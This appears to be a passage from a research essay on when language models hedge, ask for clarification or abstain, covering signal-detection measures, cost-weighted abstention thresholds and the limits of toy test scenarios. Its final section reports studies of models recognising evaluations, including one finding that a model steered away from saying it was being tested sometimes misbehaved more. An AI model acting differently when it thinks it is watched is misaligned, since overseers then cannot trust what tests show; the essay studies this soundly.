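The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to the shortened questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to the full ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Sadi and colleagues conclude that the wording of a guess doesn't reveal that it is a guess. That is mostly fair, but their comparison leaves out the right answers, where hedging doubled from 8.2% on the full questions to 16.4% on the shortened ones. Over all answers, the models hedged about 22% on the shortened questions and 14% on the full ones. So the models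 did hedge more when information was missing, but the difference is much too small for a user to rely on.

The comparison also excludes the third of cases in which the models asked for clarification or declined to answer. Those were probably the questions with the most obvious gaps. In the rest, a model may not have detected that information was missing, so it would have had no reason to hedge about it.

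If we treat a missing subject as the signal and asking or declining as the response, the five models together have a d′ of about 1.7 and a criterion of about 1.3. They seldom ask or decline when a question is complete, and they often answer when it is incomplete. GPT-4o did the same on word problems with a missing premise, where its criterion was also 1.3. The models and questions differ, but the tendency to answer incomplete questions doesn't seem to be limited to artificial arithmetic.

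Sadi and colleagues took their questions from public test collections, so they didn't observe real users. They cite an analysis of 369,837 real queries that linked missing information to more made-up answers. That makes the problem relevant to ordinary use, but it doesn't show how models word their answers to those queries. To find out, someone would have to judge how well the evidence supported each answer in real conversations and compare that with the answer's wording.

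### What the stories leave out

The toy story contains almost nothing except evidence and a question. This makes answers easy to grade, but the story leaves out several things that could affect hedging in ordinary use.

One difference is that, in ordinary use, what a model learned in training can conflict with the text. Training tells it nothing about the toy in the test story. But if a user pastes in a leaflet that gives an unusual dose for a common drug, the model may have learned a different dose. Its answer then depends on which source it relies on, and it might hedge even though the leaflet is clear. A model that handles the toy story well could handle this conflict badly.

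The story also doesn't say why anyone is asking, which can change the most helpful answer even when the evidence is the same. Someone about to leave for the airport may want to know only where to look first for their passport, so "Try the blue box" is a good answer even if the passport could also be in the green one. An insurance investigator needs to hear about both boxes. Ulmer and colleagues explain that people also hedge to protect their reputation, since a firm claim brings more criticism if it turns out to be wrong.

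The conversation around a question can greatly change how often a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models evidence along with an earlier claim about the answer. When the evidence was neutral and a user insisted on the claim, abstention rose by 41.3 points in gpt-oss and 21.1 points in Qwen3.5, but hardly changed in Gemma. When the claim appeared as a confident earlier reply from the assistant, Gemma's abstention fell by 31.9 points. The insisting user also asked the model to confirm the claim, so some of the increase may reflect models saying they couldn't confirm it. Even so, a single abstention rate from a story without a conversation can't predict these differences.

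Mistakes in the story have no consequences, but in ordinary use a wrong answer about a drug dose can do far more harm than a wrong answer to a practice algebra problem. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for error, L. They had language models compare questions in groups of four and pick those where a failure would matter most and least, then checked a sample of the results against human judgements. They also set a penalty, C, for refusing a question that has an answer, because the user then has to look for help elsewhere.

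A right answer again earns 1 point, so a model with a probability p of being right on such a question should answer when

p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L)

If refusing carries no penalty, this is the earlier threshold, which is 0.8 for L = 4. With C = 2, the value Lei and colleagues mainly use, the threshold falls to 0.4. With the same C and a more harmful mistake, L = 20, it rises to 0.86. A model that always hedged below 80% confidence would be too cautious about the milder mistake and slightly too bold about the more harmful one.

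Lei and colleagues tested 20 models and found that better problem-solving didn't guarantee better decisions about when to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol got 75% of the answerable questions right, compared with 61% for GPT-5, but it refused only 62% of the questions that called for refusal, compared with 80% for GPT-5. GPT-5 scored slightly higher overall once the costs were included.

Turning on reasoning made all four models tested refuse fewer of the questions they should have refused. For GPT-5.6 Luna, correct refusals fell from 79% to 63%. Its needless refusals also fell, from about 12% to 4%, so its d′ hardly changed (1.99 to 2.08) while its criterion rose from 0.20 to 0.72. Two of the other models show the same pattern, but Qwen3.7 Plus became worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions come from *AbstentionBench*, so these results extend the earlier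 finding about reasoning to newer models but not to new kinds of question.

Adding a penalty to a toy scenario may not reproduce the effect of real stakes. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes leading models as "effectively penalty-blind" when a prompt states the penalty for an error, and Wang and colleagues found much the same with *RiskEval*.

Finally, the model doesn't have to look for evidence, because it can safely assume that the story contains everything it needs. A model that searches files or websites has to judge whether it has looked hard enough. If it finds no note about the green box, the note may not exist, or the model may have searched in the wrong place. A test that supplies the evidence can't measure doubt about the search.

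Researchers deliberately leave pushy users, conflicting background knowledge and poor searches out of these scenarios, so none of them can explain why a model says "must" when two boxes are still possible. Such a mistake is a reasonable warning about ordinary use, because many ordinary questions require the same step along with harder ones. A correct answer is weaker evidence about ordinary use, since the model may still fail at the harder steps.

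I think this is a good defence of the design but not of broad claims based on it. Researchers could keep the control and still learn more by adding one feature at a time to both versions of a matched pair. They could add a user who needs to leave in five minutes, then a cost for looking in the wrong box, then a folder of notes that the model has to search. If d′ drops only when they add the folder, they have found where the result stops applying.

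### Whether models recognise the test

A story about a toy in one of three coloured boxes looks like a test. If models recognise tests and behave differently in them, even carefully built scenarios could misrepresent how they hedge in ordinary use.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) controlled the format of the prompts and concluded that such probes may respond to the typical layout of test questions rather than to anything the model represents about being tested. That study used only simple probes on one small Llama model. Asking the model is also unreliable, because *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model that identifies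 a test when asked may not have recognised it while answering.

Models can also recognise a test without changing their behaviour much. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) describes earlier work in which models identified tests better than chance, and another study in which stating that they were being tested had only a limited effect on their behaviour. But in safety tests, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic found that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from stating that it was being tested sometimes made it more likely to misbehave.

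None of these studies measured hedging. Recognising a test could make a model more careful about missing information, or it could make the model assume that every question has one right answer. Either change might affect both versions of a matched pair equally and shift only the model's threshold for hedging. But a model that recognised a familiar type of trick question might also look for the trick, which would raise its d′ above its level in ordinary use.

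A researcher could test this by putting the same evidence into an ordinary message. Instead of a toy and three boxes, a user might write that their passport is in the desk, the suitcase or the car, and that they have emptied the desk. In a second version, they have emptied the suitcase too. Each version leaves as many possibilities open as the matching toy story, so a difference in d′ or the criterion would show that the presentation matters. It wouldn't prove that the model responds differently when a prompt resembles a test, because the passport message also involves someone who needs help.
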